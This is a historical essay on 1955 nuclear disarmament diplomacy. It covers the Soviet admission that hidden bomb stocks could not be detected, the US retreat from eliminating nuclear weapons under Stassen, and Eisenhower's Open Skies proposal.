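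Two years spent building confidence would also have made the old stock harder to account for, because production continued. At the 1954 rate of about 360 kg a year, the running total of Soviet plutonium from Diakov's figures would have grown from 1,400 kg to 2,120 kg by the end of 1956, when weapons manufacture was due to stop. At 6 kg per bomb, an uncertainty of 5 per cent would then have covered about 18 hidden bombs instead of 12, and 20 per cent about 71 instead of 47, an increase of about half in each case. These figures are rough and leave out uranium.

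Ending weapons manufacture would not necessarily have ended the production of plutonium and enriched uranium. The Soviet and Western plans of March both required states to use existing nuclear materials only for peaceful purposes, but Clemens and Griffiths note that nobody in the Subcommittee had proposed to stop producing these materials. Spender pointed out that nuclear power stations could make explosive material with little or no alteration. He concluded that states would have to declare practically every atomic installation as a potential military one, and that inspecting them all would become a serious problem once nuclear power was a major industry.

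### Candour or an excuse

Moscow gave up a useful position by making the admission. For years it had called for a simple ban on nuclear weapons and treated Western questions about inspection as obstruction. After 10 May that position was hard to maintain, because the Soviet proposal itself contained the main argument against a ban without inspection. The admission was also technically correct, and Bulganin made it to his allies as well as to the West. This supports the view that Soviet leaders had thought about the problem and were being frank.

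On the other reading, the admission was a respectable reason for keeping inspectors out. The Soviet Union was a closed country with much more to lose from foreign inspection than the United States, and its statement on control led to the conclusion that states should not yet have to open their industry. That conclusion does not follow from the impossibility of perfect control, because access to plants and records would still have narrowed inspectors' error a good deal. A government that wanted disarmament could have asked for the best control available or settled for a less ambitious treaty, but Moscow asked for the most ambitious treaty and offered limited control.

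At the Geneva summit in July, Bulganin presented a revised version that left out the political declaration, the two-year timetable, the closing of foreign bases and the statement about clandestine weapons. Dropping the statement was odd on either reading, whether Moscow regarded it as an important truth or needed it as an excuse. Moscow had not disowned it either, since on 22 September the Soviet delegation sent the Secretary-General a letter, catalogued as the United Nations' *Regulation, limitation and balanced reduction of all armed forces and all armaments* (1955), with both the original proposal and the July version annexed. The full text of the original also appeared in New York as a 12-page pamphlet, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), with the words "Strict international control and inspection" on the cover, although the text explained why such control was not yet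 possible.

By 1956 Moscow had also withdrawn its claim that large-scale disarmament had to wait for confidence and political settlements, according to a speaker in the Disarmament Commission whose remarks the United Nations published. It had held that position for about a year. Gromyko confirmed the change in reply to the speaker's questions.

In *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) allow that the whole conciliatory line may have been a tactic. A friendly position on disarmament helped to reduce tension with the West, and Moscow could have wanted that without ever intending to accept serious inspection. They also think fear of nuclear war gave Moscow a genuine reason to want arms control, and they admit they cannot determine how the two motives were related.

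The readings are compatible, since a government can say something true because it is convenient. Moscow's willingness to accept feasible inspection, such as visits to arms factories and barracks, was a better test of Soviet intentions. In December Nutting said that he had repeatedly asked for a control organ with adequate powers and had received no answer. His complaint counts against the Soviet position on inspection, but it does not show that Soviet leaders disbelieved their own statements about secret weapons.

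### The first Western replies

Jules Moch, the French delegate, responded the same day, calling the proposal "historic" because it repeated earlier Western proposals and adding that it looked "too good to be true". The others replied at the next meeting, two days later. James Wadsworth of the United States was "gratified" that the Soviet Union had largely accepted concepts his side had long been putting forward. Johnson of Canada spoke of "a marked advance" and Nutting of "an encouraging development and a significant advance".

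The praise was mostly for the terms Moscow had adopted from the West. Nutting said in December that he had called the plan an advance for that reason, but had also found it inadequate as a guarantee that states would disarm. Wadsworth's welcome committed his government to little, since Washington had still not approved the 75 per cent compromise and had begun an internal review of its whole disarmament policy.

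The delegates had little time to find out how much they agreed on. On 10 May, the day the plan appeared, the Western powers invited Moscow to a meeting of heads of government, and Clemens and Griffiths suggest that the Soviet leaders may have timed their proposal to improve the atmosphere for it. The Western delegations wanted to adjourn, apparently because the summit might change the terms of discussion. The Soviet delegation objected that the Subcommittee should keep working so that the leaders would have the basis of an agreement. The Western majority prevailed, and the Subcommittee adjourned from 18 May until 29 August.

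## How the United States stopped proposing elimination, March to September 1955

When the Soviet plan appeared in May 1955, senior officials in Washington already doubted that anyone could verify the elimination of nuclear weapons. They had discussed the problem in January, and the American delegation had raised it in the Subcommittee in March. By September the United States had suspended all its earlier disarmament positions. The minutes of the policy meetings in January, February and May contain no estimate of how much bomb material inspectors might miss.

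### The doubt before Stassen's review

On 4 January, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles met Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson and Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that made the country's bomb material. They were reviewing NSC 112, the 1951 paper that set out the principles of American disarmament policy. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955), Major General Loper of the Defense Department said that neither the United Nations control plan nor any other could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons "because of the impossibility of accounting fully for past production of fissionable materials". He thought the United States would endanger the free nations if it kept saying that it wanted to eliminate them.

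Strauss, who said the AEC had studied the question technically rather than philosophically, also concluded that nobody could ever be sure a state had given up all its nuclear weapons. Robert Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, added that inspection was becoming harder as inventories of nuclear material grew.

They disagreed about what to do. Loper mentioned a suggestion that the United States should support reducing nuclear weapons instead of eliminating them. Strauss read out an AEC plan under which states would first disclose their nuclear and conventional armaments, and the United States would not cut its nuclear forces until inspectors had verified that the disclosures were accurate and complete. Bowie wanted to start with something smaller, such as inspecting a halt in the production of nuclear fuel.

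Bowie's proposed halt in production fitted the problem best because it would at least stop the uncertainty from growing. Taken literally, the AEC plan had the same flaw as elimination. If inspectors could not be sure of finding every weapon, they could not be sure that a state had disclosed them all, so the American cuts might never begin.

Wilson said that nobody could lose "the secret of the atom", so in a major war any country that could make nuclear weapons would do so, whatever it had signed. Better accounting would not have answered this objection. According to Bowie's summary, Wilson's department also held that no disarmament would serve American security for the foreseeable future. In a June 1954 memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954), the heads of the armed services, had called it "most unrealistic" to expect any agreement with Moscow that would not seriously harm American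 security.

President Eisenhower had been more willing to give up nuclear weapons. Dulles recalled him saying that if the world could get rid of them, he would not insist on conventional cuts as well. The United States had far more industry than any rival, and without nuclear weapons no enemy could destroy that industry. It would then deter a general war or help to win one.

By 10 February Eisenhower had changed his mind. He told the National Security Council, his main forum for deciding foreign and military policy, that he would still accept abolition "right this minute" if somebody could show him a foolproof system. But he was now convinced that nobody could devise one, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), so he again supported the official position, which linked nuclear disarmament to conventional cuts.

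At the same meeting the Council recommended that Eisenhower appoint a special representative to review disarmament policy full-time. Meanwhile, the delegation would keep supporting the United Nations plan but adjust its emphasis to "take account of presently-accumulated stockpiles", and would avoid commitments that might interfere with later proposals. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, expected the London talks to be largely a cold war exercise and said the delegates would not have to reveal a firm position.

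In March the US delegation told the Subcommittee of difficulties in "accounting fully for all past production of nuclear materials". Loper had used similar wording in January but had called the task impossible. For some months the United States still formally supported elimination while warning that it might be unable to verify it. The Soviet proposal of 10 May had the same inconsistency.

### Stassen's report of 26 May

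Eisenhower appointed Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, as his Special Assistant for Disarmament on 19 March. Stassen held the post until February 1958, according to the Eisenhower Library. His studies became American policy if the Council agreed and the President approved them.

Eisenhower and Stassen met for fifteen minutes on 22 March to discuss the arrangements, according to the State Department's *Report of a Conference Between the President and His Special Assistant (Stassen)* (1955). Stassen wanted experienced analysts and was asking the AEC and the State Department for two each and each of the military services for one. Eisenhower told him to explore every possible idea. He also liked a newspaper's suggestion that Stassen be called "Secretary of Peace". Over the next month Stassen assembled a staff of nine, including three military officers.

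Stassen presented his first report to the Council on 26 May, 16 days after the Soviet plan appeared. The report was top secret and came in three volumes, one of them consisting of the charts for his presentation, according to the State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy*. According to the Pentagon's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* (Condit, 1998), Stassen rejected the Soviet plan in its existing form because he considered its control procedures grossly inadequate, without trying to settle whether it was propaganda or a serious offer.

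His own proposal rested on two assumptions:

1. Nobody could discover all existing nuclear weapons, so nobody could ever verify total nuclear disarmament.
2. If both sides kept arming at the current rate, the Soviet Union would become able to destroy the United States.

Because the first assumption ruled out elimination and the second made it dangerous to do nothing, Stassen proposed freezing armaments at existing levels. States would disclose all their armaments and stop making and testing nuclear weapons. An international commission with unrestricted rights of inspection would supervise them. Stassen thought Moscow might accept because the freeze would keep nuclear weapons away from Germany, Japan and China, save money, and stop the United States from adding bases around Soviet territory.

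In his summary, Condit presents the impossibility of finding every weapon as a premise of the plan rather than a finding of the review. Loper, Strauss and Eisenhower had all accepted it before Stassen took office. Stassen built a policy on it, under which the United States would keep its bombs and so have less to fear from hidden ones.

### The Council's first discussion

Eisenhower largely agreed that a ban or an agreement on elimination was unlikely to remove the danger. But he thought Stassen had paid too little attention to aircraft, submarines and long-range missiles. He wanted the control commission to inspect the means of delivery as well as the places where states made or stored bombs, and to have the right to put radar stations in any country. Stassen replied that his system already implied such measures. States would report flights and troop movements in advance, so an unreported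 movement would be a warning of attack.

Later in the meeting Stassen listed the main decisions his report required. The first was that American policy "should no longer propose the elimination of nuclear weapons" as part of an arms control system, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). He also wanted the Council to consider concentrating on delivery systems to prevent surprise attack. American and Soviet officials would both sit on the inspection commissions, because he did not want to rely on neutral commissions like those in Korea.

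The memorandum records no objection to dropping elimination, and nobody in it asks how many weapons might escape the inspectors. Vice President Richard Nixon raised the related problem that an agreement between Washington and Moscow would eventually have to include China, which the United States did not recognise. Stassen answered that the two countries could manage without China for the first five or ten years. The United States would keep its "great nuclear capability" during that time, he said, so it need not worry much if Moscow smuggled a few bombs to the Chinese.

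A freeze therefore needed less accurate accounting than elimination, although a state could still understate its old stock when it disclosed its armaments.

The Council did not adopt the plan that day but sent the report to the departments and asked Stassen to return on 1 July with their views. Stassen hoped to get the government's top two hundred policymakers to agree before a possible summit. Eisenhower worried that so many readers would cause a leak, which would let Moscow treat American concessions as its minimum demands.

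### The replies in June

During June, Stassen and his staff met the CIA, the State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the AEC. In a written reply on 16 June, the Joint Chiefs complained that the plan was only a first step, with no later stages and no settlement of the political disputes between the two blocs. They thought Stassen overestimated the protection it would give against surprise attack and neglected the danger of smaller wars. They also thought world opinion might make it hard for Washington to leave the agreement, even after serious Soviet violations. They preferred a comprehensive programme covering nuclear and conventional arms, carried out alongside or after a political settlement.

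The Joint Chiefs also doubted that the Soviet Union would accept permanent military inferiority. This was a reasonable criticism of a freeze, since the United States had about twelve times as many nuclear weapons in 1955, based on the official American total and an estimate of the Soviet one. In Condit's summary of their reply, the Chiefs neither disputed Stassen's claim about hidden weapons nor offered evidence for it. They mostly disagreed with him about whether an arms agreement could come before a political settlement.

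Stassen circulated a revised plan on 23 June. He added a freeze on foreign bases and military budgets, special limits for German and Japanese forces, and a right to take countermeasures if another country committed a serious violation. He claimed that most departments now preferred his policy to the existing one. The Joint Chiefs told Wilson on 27 June that this did not reflect their view, and Wilson endorsed their objections in a memorandum to Eisenhower the next day. The Defense Department preferred continuing the arms competition to signing any agreement it thought likely.

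The State Department objected to giving up elimination. It wanted the first phase to include some reductions in nuclear and conventional weapons, and the United States to hold out some hope of eventual elimination. Condit does not say that the department had found a way to verify elimination. A distant goal could still be useful in diplomacy, and both State and Defense thought the plan needed to be more attractive to Moscow.

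When the Council met on 30 June, Dulles argued that the United States had to make some progress on disarmament or risk losing its allies and its overseas bases. He believed internal difficulties were making Soviet leaders want some arms reduction. Stassen's proposal would take advantage of this while freezing American nuclear superiority. Wilson replied that he did not expect every political dispute to be settled first, but he did want real progress. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that effective inspection would require vast policing and spying systems on both sides.

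Eisenhower and Dulles disagreed with the military position. Eisenhower thought a freeze could be a basis for negotiation and would show whether Moscow had changed its mind about inspection. But he withheld a decision on Stassen's plan and ordered further study of an acceptable inspection system. He also told Stassen to include an international pool of nuclear material for peaceful use.

The Council took a formal action that day. A later report by the Special Assistant, enclosed in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, cites that action and a June 1957 policy paper as the basis for a policy of working towards international limits on armed forces and weapons and cuts in both. The report's statement of that policy neither mentions elimination nor rules it out. American policy had therefore moved away from elimination by the end of June 1955 without a clear decision to abandon it.

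### A technical claim without a figure

The AEC was best placed to estimate the uncertainty because it ran the American plants and could compare its production records with the material it held. An estimate for the Soviet Union would have been less reliable, but the AEC could at least have described the errors to expect if inspectors had full access and honest records. Strauss offered a technical judgement at a meeting in January, but the State Department's memorandum of the meeting gives no figure to support it. The arguments Condit reports from Dulles and the Joint Chiefs in June are diplomatic and military.

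All these officials asked whether inspection could be perfect. Loper wanted a guarantee, Strauss wanted assurance, and Eisenhower wanted a foolproof system. They were right that inspection could not meet that standard, because even a small measurement error leaves some doubt about a large stock. But they could not learn from that standard whether inspectors might miss one bomb or a hundred, or how many missed bombs the United States could tolerate. Without those numbers, they could not tell whether opening Soviet plants and archives would have made elimination acceptable, or how soon continued production would rule it out.

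A government giving up all its weapons could reasonably refuse to accept any such risk. But with an estimate, the Council would have known whether the risk was small or large.

### "Reserved and inactive"

In his Open Skies speech at the Geneva summit on 21 July, Eisenhower said publicly that the United States had not yet found a technically feasible way to verify that states had destroyed all their nuclear weapons. The Subcommittee was due to meet again on 29 August, and the American delegation needed something to say about proposals that its government no longer fully supported.

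Stassen, who was now also deputy representative on the Disarmament Commission, wrote to Dulles and Lodge on 5 August with a plan for the talks that included giving earlier American positions an "inactive status". Lodge replied in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)* (1955) that he found this satisfactory, although he was not sure he knew what all the earlier positions were. He also asked how inactive status would affect the British, French and Canadian positions, and warned that seeking the three governments' agreement before 29 August could cause serious delay.

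This was a practical problem because the allies had sponsored some of those positions jointly with the United States. Lodge thought Britain and France were too ready to take Soviet proposals at face value. He wanted Stassen to put Open Skies first so that the allies could not "wriggle away" from it.

On 25 August Stassen invited two Soviet diplomats, Sergei Striganov and Aleksandr Zinchuk, to the State Department. He told them that the United States would treat the positions it had taken in the United Nations and the Subcommittee as "reserved and inactive". This meant that it would neither withdraw nor reaffirm them, according to *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955* (1955). He explained that the government needed to study what inspection could do and that technology was changing. He said that many of the old positions needed re-examining in the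 light of the new inspection programme.

Neither reason referred to nuclear stockpiles. The notice applied not only to elimination but to everything else the United States had proposed in either body, including limits on the size of armies and the order in which disarmament should happen. Moscow had accepted much of this in May.

Stassen's explanation to the diplomats was also more hopeful than his report to the Council. He told them that the positions were on hold pending further study of inspection, which suggested that the study might revive them. But in the report he had assumed that nobody could ever verify total nuclear disarmament. Unless the study overturned that assumption, it could revive the proposals on force levels but not the one on elimination.

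Striganov and Zinchuk do not seem to have asked about the reservation. They were interested in another of Stassen's ideas, panels of experts that would test inspection methods at selected sites in each country. They asked two or three times whether the panels would come up in New York and whether their members would come from several countries. Stassen thought the panels would probably be mixed.

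The talks resumed at the United Nations in New York. Time's *The First Testing* lists the delegates as Stassen and Lodge for the United States, Anthony Nutting for Britain, Jules Moch for France, Paul Martin for Canada and Arkady Sobolev for the Soviet Union. Stassen formally entered the reservation in the Subcommittee on 6 September.

Moscow kept pressing its plan, which it had based partly on those positions. On 19 September Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower that Open Skies did not address the main question, how to stop the arms race, and that adopting the Soviet proposals of 10 May would solve it. Britain and France still supported staged disarmament, as their 1956 plan showed. But the United States no longer offered the terms on which the two sides had seemed to be converging.

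The reservation was easier for Washington than an open withdrawal because the government did not have to announce that it had given up on abolishing nuclear weapons, or choose between Stassen's freeze and the Pentagon's objections to it. The reservation also left the American delegates with little to say about disarmament beyond inspection.

### The inspection studies

Stassen had told Wilson on 19 August that he was appointing task groups of private citizens to design a comprehensive inspection system. Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who invented the cyclotron, led the group on nuclear materials. It had the most difficult subject, since the problem of finding old bomb material had undermined the case for elimination. No solution was public when Spender raised the problem at the United Nations in December.

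The Defense Department was responsible for the military part, and the Joint Chiefs submitted their plan on 19 October. They wanted to begin with Open Skies, then extend inspection across the United States and the Soviet Union, and finally bring in other countries. They estimated that the second step would need 35,738 military personnel for ground inspection, and four Air Force wings and four Navy squadrons for aerial surveillance. Even if all the ground personnel had worked in the Soviet Union, each would have had more than 600 square kilometres to cover.

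The Joint Chiefs soon worried that other officials would consider the number excessive. At Radford's request, Leslie Stevens, a retired vice admiral, wrote a critical report on the staffing. Yet under the plan, those inspectors would do very little about nuclear stocks. In the first step they could check nuclear weapon storage sites only from the outside, and the list of installations open to inspection excluded those associated with nuclear weapons.

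In the second step the two countries would also exchange information about how they distributed nuclear weapons from storage sites to military units, and inspectors would verify some of it. This could help reveal preparations for an attack, because a government would probably move weapons to its bomber bases beforehand. But it would not reveal a bomb that stayed in an undeclared store. Condit's account of the plan includes no audit of production records or measurement of fissile material, and inspectors would have needed both to estimate how much fissile material a country had made.

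## Open Skies and the turn to preventing surprise attack

On 20 July 1955, the day before he announced Open Skies, Eisenhower had lunch in Geneva with Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, whom he had known since the war. He told Zhukov that either country could hide five hundred atomic bombs from any inspector, but that neither could hide its airfields, long-range bombers or missile factories. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Luncheon, President’s Villa, Geneva* (1955), Zhukov agreed in principle to inspection of these installations and said it would be politically possible in the Soviet Union.

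Five hundred bombs would have been about a fifth of the American stockpile at the end of 1955 and two and a half times the estimated Soviet stockpile. Eisenhower probably picked a round number, but he evidently thought inspection would be worth having even if it could miss a whole arsenal.

### Why warning could replace counting

Dulles told the National Security Council on 28 July that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain that retaliation would not destroy it. In 1955 an attacker could hope for that certainty only by destroying most of the other side's bombers on the ground. This required surprise, because a defender with enough warning could disperse its bombers or get them into the air. Dulles said the President's plan could prevent nuclear war by making a surprise attack impossible, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting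 of the National Security Council* (1955).

On this reasoning, inspectors did not need to know how many bombs a country had, because a large attack also needed bombers, crews, airfields and fuel, which were much harder to hide. A government might still smuggle a few bombs into a foreign harbour, but those would not destroy a bomber force spread over many bases.

The reasoning required both sides to keep nuclear weapons, because a country that cannot retaliate gains much less from a warning. Open Skies therefore suited a government that no longer expected to eliminate these weapons. The CIA's *IAC Task Force on President's Proposal Proposed Terms of Reference* (1955) put the plan under "security", as opposed to disarmament.

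### The Quantico panel

McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, traces the idea to Nelson Rockefeller, another of Eisenhower's special assistants. Eisenhower had asked him for an American answer to the Soviet plan of 10 May. In June Rockefeller brought 11 specialists to the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, where they spent six days looking for ways to exploit the Communist bloc's weaknesses. Their most original suggestion was a convention allowing aircraft of any nationality to fly over any country for peaceful purposes.

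The panel seems to have thought that Moscow might make concessions. In *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, an internal memorandum attacking the panel's work, Lieutenant Colonel P. J. Corso (1955) complained that it believed Soviet leaders were acting out of fear of Western strength and might even withdraw from Eastern Europe. He called the first belief illusory and the second wishful thinking.

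But Washington could benefit from the proposal whatever Moscow answered. McDonnell explains that if Soviet leaders accepted, the United States would learn far more than it gave away, and if they refused, they would look unwilling to work for peace. *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal and its later revival, describes it as both a test of how serious Moscow was about disarmament and an attempt to see behind Soviet secrecy.

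Eisenhower had not mentioned aerial photography to Zhukov at lunch. He never explained the omission, but McDonnell suspects he wanted the Soviets to approve the general idea first, so that a later refusal would look worse. McDonnell also thinks Eisenhower would have been delighted if the Soviets had accepted.

The Americans took care to make the offer look spontaneous. According to Goodpaster (1955), *Memorandum of a Meeting With the President, President’s Villa, Geneva*, Dulles had told Eisenhower on 16 July that "photographic inspection" seemed very promising. Four days later, in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, Dulles warned that nobody in Washington should suggest the move was "premeditated and prearranged", partly because of relations with Britain and France. The State Department told seven congressional leaders before Eisenhower spoke.

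### The offer and the Soviet control posts

Eisenhower (1955) began his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* with the limits of inspection. He said the United States had no sure way to check that nuclear weapons had been eliminated and knew of no accounting method that would reveal what a country really spent on arms. Many past disarmament proposals had therefore gone further than inspectors could check.

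Eisenhower then proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union immediately exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. Analysts could use the blueprint to decide where to look and the photographs to help check it, since an airfield missing from the blueprint would probably show up on film. A week later, Stassen and Eisenhower made clear that the exchange did not include the design of nuclear weapons.

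On 30 August the American delegation gave the Subcommittee an outline plan for doing this. The blueprints were to cover the strength, command structure and location of each country's forces, and to list its military plants and installations. The intelligence task force had by then concluded that inspection might have to extend beyond the two countries, because American bombers also used bases on allied territory and the Soviet Union could attack from its allies' territory. On 7 October the United States proposed extending the plan to other countries, including those with American bases.

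Bulganin had repeated the Soviet offer of ground control posts on the day of Eisenhower's speech. The two schemes compare as follows.

| | Open Skies, as offered in July | Soviet control posts |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Exchange of blueprints, then aerial photography | Observers at fixed posts |
| Places covered | The whole of each country | Large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields |
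| Countries | United States and Soviet Union | States in the disarmament programme |
| Inspectors | Each country inspects the other | An international control organ |
| Start | Immediately, before any disarmament | During the first stage of disarmament |
| Best at detecting | Airfields, aircraft and large installations | Movements of troops and heavy equipment |

Eisenhower told Khrushchev that the posts would need too many inspectors to be practical. Khrushchev replied that the posts were meant to reveal any forward movement of a country's forces, and Eisenhower concluded that Soviet leaders were preoccupied with land warfare. They had good reason to be, since the German army had invaded their country in 1941, and Zhukov had said at lunch that it did not want to repeat that experience.

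Ground posts and aerial photography would have worked better together. Observers at a junction could keep watching at night and under cloud, and aircraft could photograph the many places that had no post. On 11 October Eisenhower wrote to Bulganin that the United States would accept the ground posts along with Open Skies.

### What the cameras could have detected

Aerial cameras in 1955 could show large military equipment. The scale of a photograph taken straight down is the focal length of the lens divided by the height of the aircraft. A lens with a focal length of 36 inches (0.914 metres), common in American reconnaissance cameras, gives a scale of about 1 to 13,000 at a height of 12,000 metres. If the lens and film could separate details a twentieth of a millimetre apart, analysts could make out objects about 65 centimetres across on the ground.

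Aerial inspectors under Open Skies could easily have seen a heavy bomber with a 50-metre wingspan, and could have counted hangars, fuel tanks and lorries. But they could not have spotted a plutonium core nine centimetres across, even out in the open, and they could not have told whether a bunker held nuclear weapons, or how many.

Aircraft would have needed a long time to cover the whole country. Each photograph in this example, on film measuring 9 by 18 inches, would show about 3 by 6 kilometres. A single survey of the Soviet Union would take more than 1.2 million photographs, without allowing for overlap or cloud. After that survey, aircraft could concentrate on the bases that mattered most.

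For warning of an attack, the time between flights mattered more than the sharpness of the photographs. Suppose aircraft photograph a base every *D* hours, and analysts then need *P* hours to collect, develop and interpret the film. If preparations for an attack begin just after one flight, the analysts will not learn of them until *D* + *P* hours later. With daily flights and 12 hours of processing, only preparations lasting more than 36 hours are certain to give warning before take-off. Cloud and the long Arctic night would lengthen the gap between usable photographs.

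Open Skies could therefore have revealed a build-up that took several days, such as the movement of bombers and fuel to forward bases. It could not have guaranteed warning of an attack by bombers already armed and fuelled at their usual bases, so Dulles overstated the plan's effect when he said it could make surprise attack impossible. The plan would still have made a large surprise attack harder to organise and riskier to attempt.

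Senator William Knowland thought the flights themselves might be dangerous. He imagined hundreds of Soviet aircraft, supposedly on peaceful missions, dropping nuclear bombs on the United States at the same moment. Dulles answered that the plan might need relatively few aircraft. The two countries could also have searched each aircraft before takeoff.

Missiles weakened the case for photography as a source of warning. A bomber flying 8,000 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour takes ten hours, during which radar may detect it. An intercontinental missile covers the same distance in about half an hour. The Soviet Union first tested one successfully in August 1957. Early missiles stood on large, exposed launch pads and took hours to prepare, so aircraft might have photographed the preparations. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union put missiles in underground silos, ready to fire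 within minutes, and sent others to sea in submarines. No schedule of flights could give useful warning of their launch, though photographs could still show how many silos a country had built.

### Intelligence without disarmament

Khrushchev's opinion of Open Skies at the buffet after Eisenhower's speech was "100 percent negative", according to Charles Bohlen's (1955) *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev said the plan would merely confirm the fragmentary information that the two countries' intelligence services already had. He wanted to reduce armaments, whereas the plan would leave them unchanged and might even allow them to grow. Zhukov, who had approved of inspection the day before, now agreed with him.

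Eisenhower replied that during the war Zhukov would have given a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Khrushchev and Zhukov said that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both countries against surprise attack. He later told the National Security Council that he had also offered to accept the Soviet inspection plan if Moscow accepted his, and that Khrushchev "ran out" without replying. Bohlen's record does not include this exchange.

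Khrushchev's objection was reasonable, because the two countries would not have gained equally. Moscow already knew where most American bases were, while Washington knew little about the Soviet interior. Eisenhower had told the British at breakfast on 20 July that he did not think the United States would lose anything by the exchange. McDonnell adds that the United States would have used the information to choose nuclear targets. Photographs that showed whether bombers were preparing to leave an airfield could also be used to target it. The Soviet Union had about one-twelfth as many nuclear weapons as the United States and depended more on secrecy to protect them.

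The Soviet Union would also have gained some warning, and it had more to fear from a surprise attack by the larger American force. But under the original offer, Soviet aircraft could not have photographed American bases abroad, some of which were close to Soviet borders. Bulganin complained about this in his 19 September letter to Eisenhower. The American proposal of 7 October largely resolved that complaint, and Eisenhower addressed the lack of ground posts in a letter four days later.

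Molotov nevertheless made both complaints on 10 November, when the foreign ministers met in Geneva. He also said that aerial photography would cost too much and give a foreign state information it could use for a surprise attack, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*. He would consider it only as one form of control in the "concluding stage" of an agreement to reduce armaments and ban nuclear weapons. That would have been too late for Washington, which wanted aerial photography to make the first reductions safe enough to begin.

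The United States answered the charge that Open Skies involved no disarmament by arguing that the plan would lead to some. Eisenhower had called it "but a beginning" and promised to reduce armaments as far as a proven inspection system allowed. Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary, argued at the November meeting that governments should begin mainly with conventional forces, since a small error in counting nuclear weapons could be decisive. Moscow had little assurance that nuclear reductions would ever follow, because the United States had not said what standard of proof would be enough.

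### The General Assembly vote

In December the United States, Britain, France and Canada asked the General Assembly to support the new priorities. Their draft resolution called for continued work on comprehensive disarmament, but it gave priority to Eisenhower's plan, Bulganin's control posts and any disarmament that was already feasible with safeguards.

India wanted the resolution to reaffirm all the aims of the Assembly's 1954 resolution, including the elimination of nuclear weapons, but Lodge refused. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 810th Meeting* (1955), he said that only new technical developments could make it possible to account for all nuclear material. He said elimination could return to a disarmament plan once inspectors could control it effectively, "but not before". He also refused to delay Open Skies until there was agreement on even the first disarmament measures.

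The Czechoslovak delegate, Nosek, objected that the Western powers were abandoning comprehensive disarmament to promote an exchange of military information. The Yugoslav delegate said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955) that the new approach had itself become the main source of controversy. Lodge was more hopeful. He wrote to Stassen that the clause on feasible disarmament had impressed the Soviet delegate, Kuznetsov, and brought the United States closer to what Moscow had wanted in May.

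On 16 December the Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 914 (X) by 56 votes to 7. The resolution instructed the Subcommittee to give priority to both inspection plans but did not require either government to accept the other's. Experts from ten countries met in Geneva in November 1958 to discuss surprise attack and adjourned the next month without agreement.

### Satellites and the 1992 treaty

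The United States photographed Soviet territory from the air without Soviet consent. Its U-2 spy plane first flew in August 1955 and began crossing Soviet territory in July 1956. These flights ended in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down a U-2. That August, an American Corona satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Satellites could pass over any country without using its airfields or airspace.

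In their 1972 arms agreements, the two governments promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance. The agreements limited missile launchers and missile defences, which satellites could photograph. They did not limit warheads in storage or stocks of fissile material.

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed a treaty in March 1992 that came into force in 2002. Unarmed aircraft carried cameras that could distinguish objects about 30 centimetres across, with officials from the observed country on board, and any member could obtain the pictures. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together. This limit of roughly one flight every nine days made the treaty more useful for checking where forces were based than for warning of a sudden attack.

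The United States left the treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of violations that Russia denied, and Russia left in December 2021. The remaining members, most of them European, kept it in force, although McDonnell dates it from 1992 to 2021.

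## Were the verification doubts genuine or a pretext?

The American retreat of 1955 has two competing explanations. One is that officials would have accepted deep disarmament if inspectors could police it, but backed away because they became convinced this was impossible. The other is that they did not want deep disarmament on any terms, and the difficulty of accounting for bomb material already produced gave them a respectable reason to avoid it.

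The doubt could be correct whether or not the officials who raised it were sincere, so the test of their sincerity is how they used it. Sincere officials would have raised the doubt before it became convenient, repeated it in private, and applied it only to proposals that depended on counting bomb material. Officials looking for an excuse would have first raised it when Moscow began to accept Western terms, and would have used it to abandon promises that had nothing to do with plutonium.

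### Who shared the doubt

The timing suggests that the doubts were genuine. American officials discussed the accounting problem in January 1955, at a meeting with no foreigners present, and the American delegation raised it in March, two months before the Soviet plan. So nobody in Washington invented the doubt in May to escape from a Soviet concession. But at the January meeting the Defense Department held that no disarmament would serve American security for the foreseeable future, so some officials had a motive to use the doubt as an excuse from the start.

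Other governments accepted the technical point. At the foreign ministers' meeting in November, Molotov admitted that control involved technical difficulties, though he argued that an agreement condemning nuclear weapons could build confidence anyway. Antoine Pinay of France said that governments could not yet set up a general disarmament plan. According to the State Department telegram on the meeting, he wanted the Subcommittee to study the technical difficulties of nuclear control. France had no nuclear weapons to protect and had helped to write the 1954 plan for eliminating them, so Pinay's view is some evidence that the doubts were genuine, although France also relied on American bombs for its defence.

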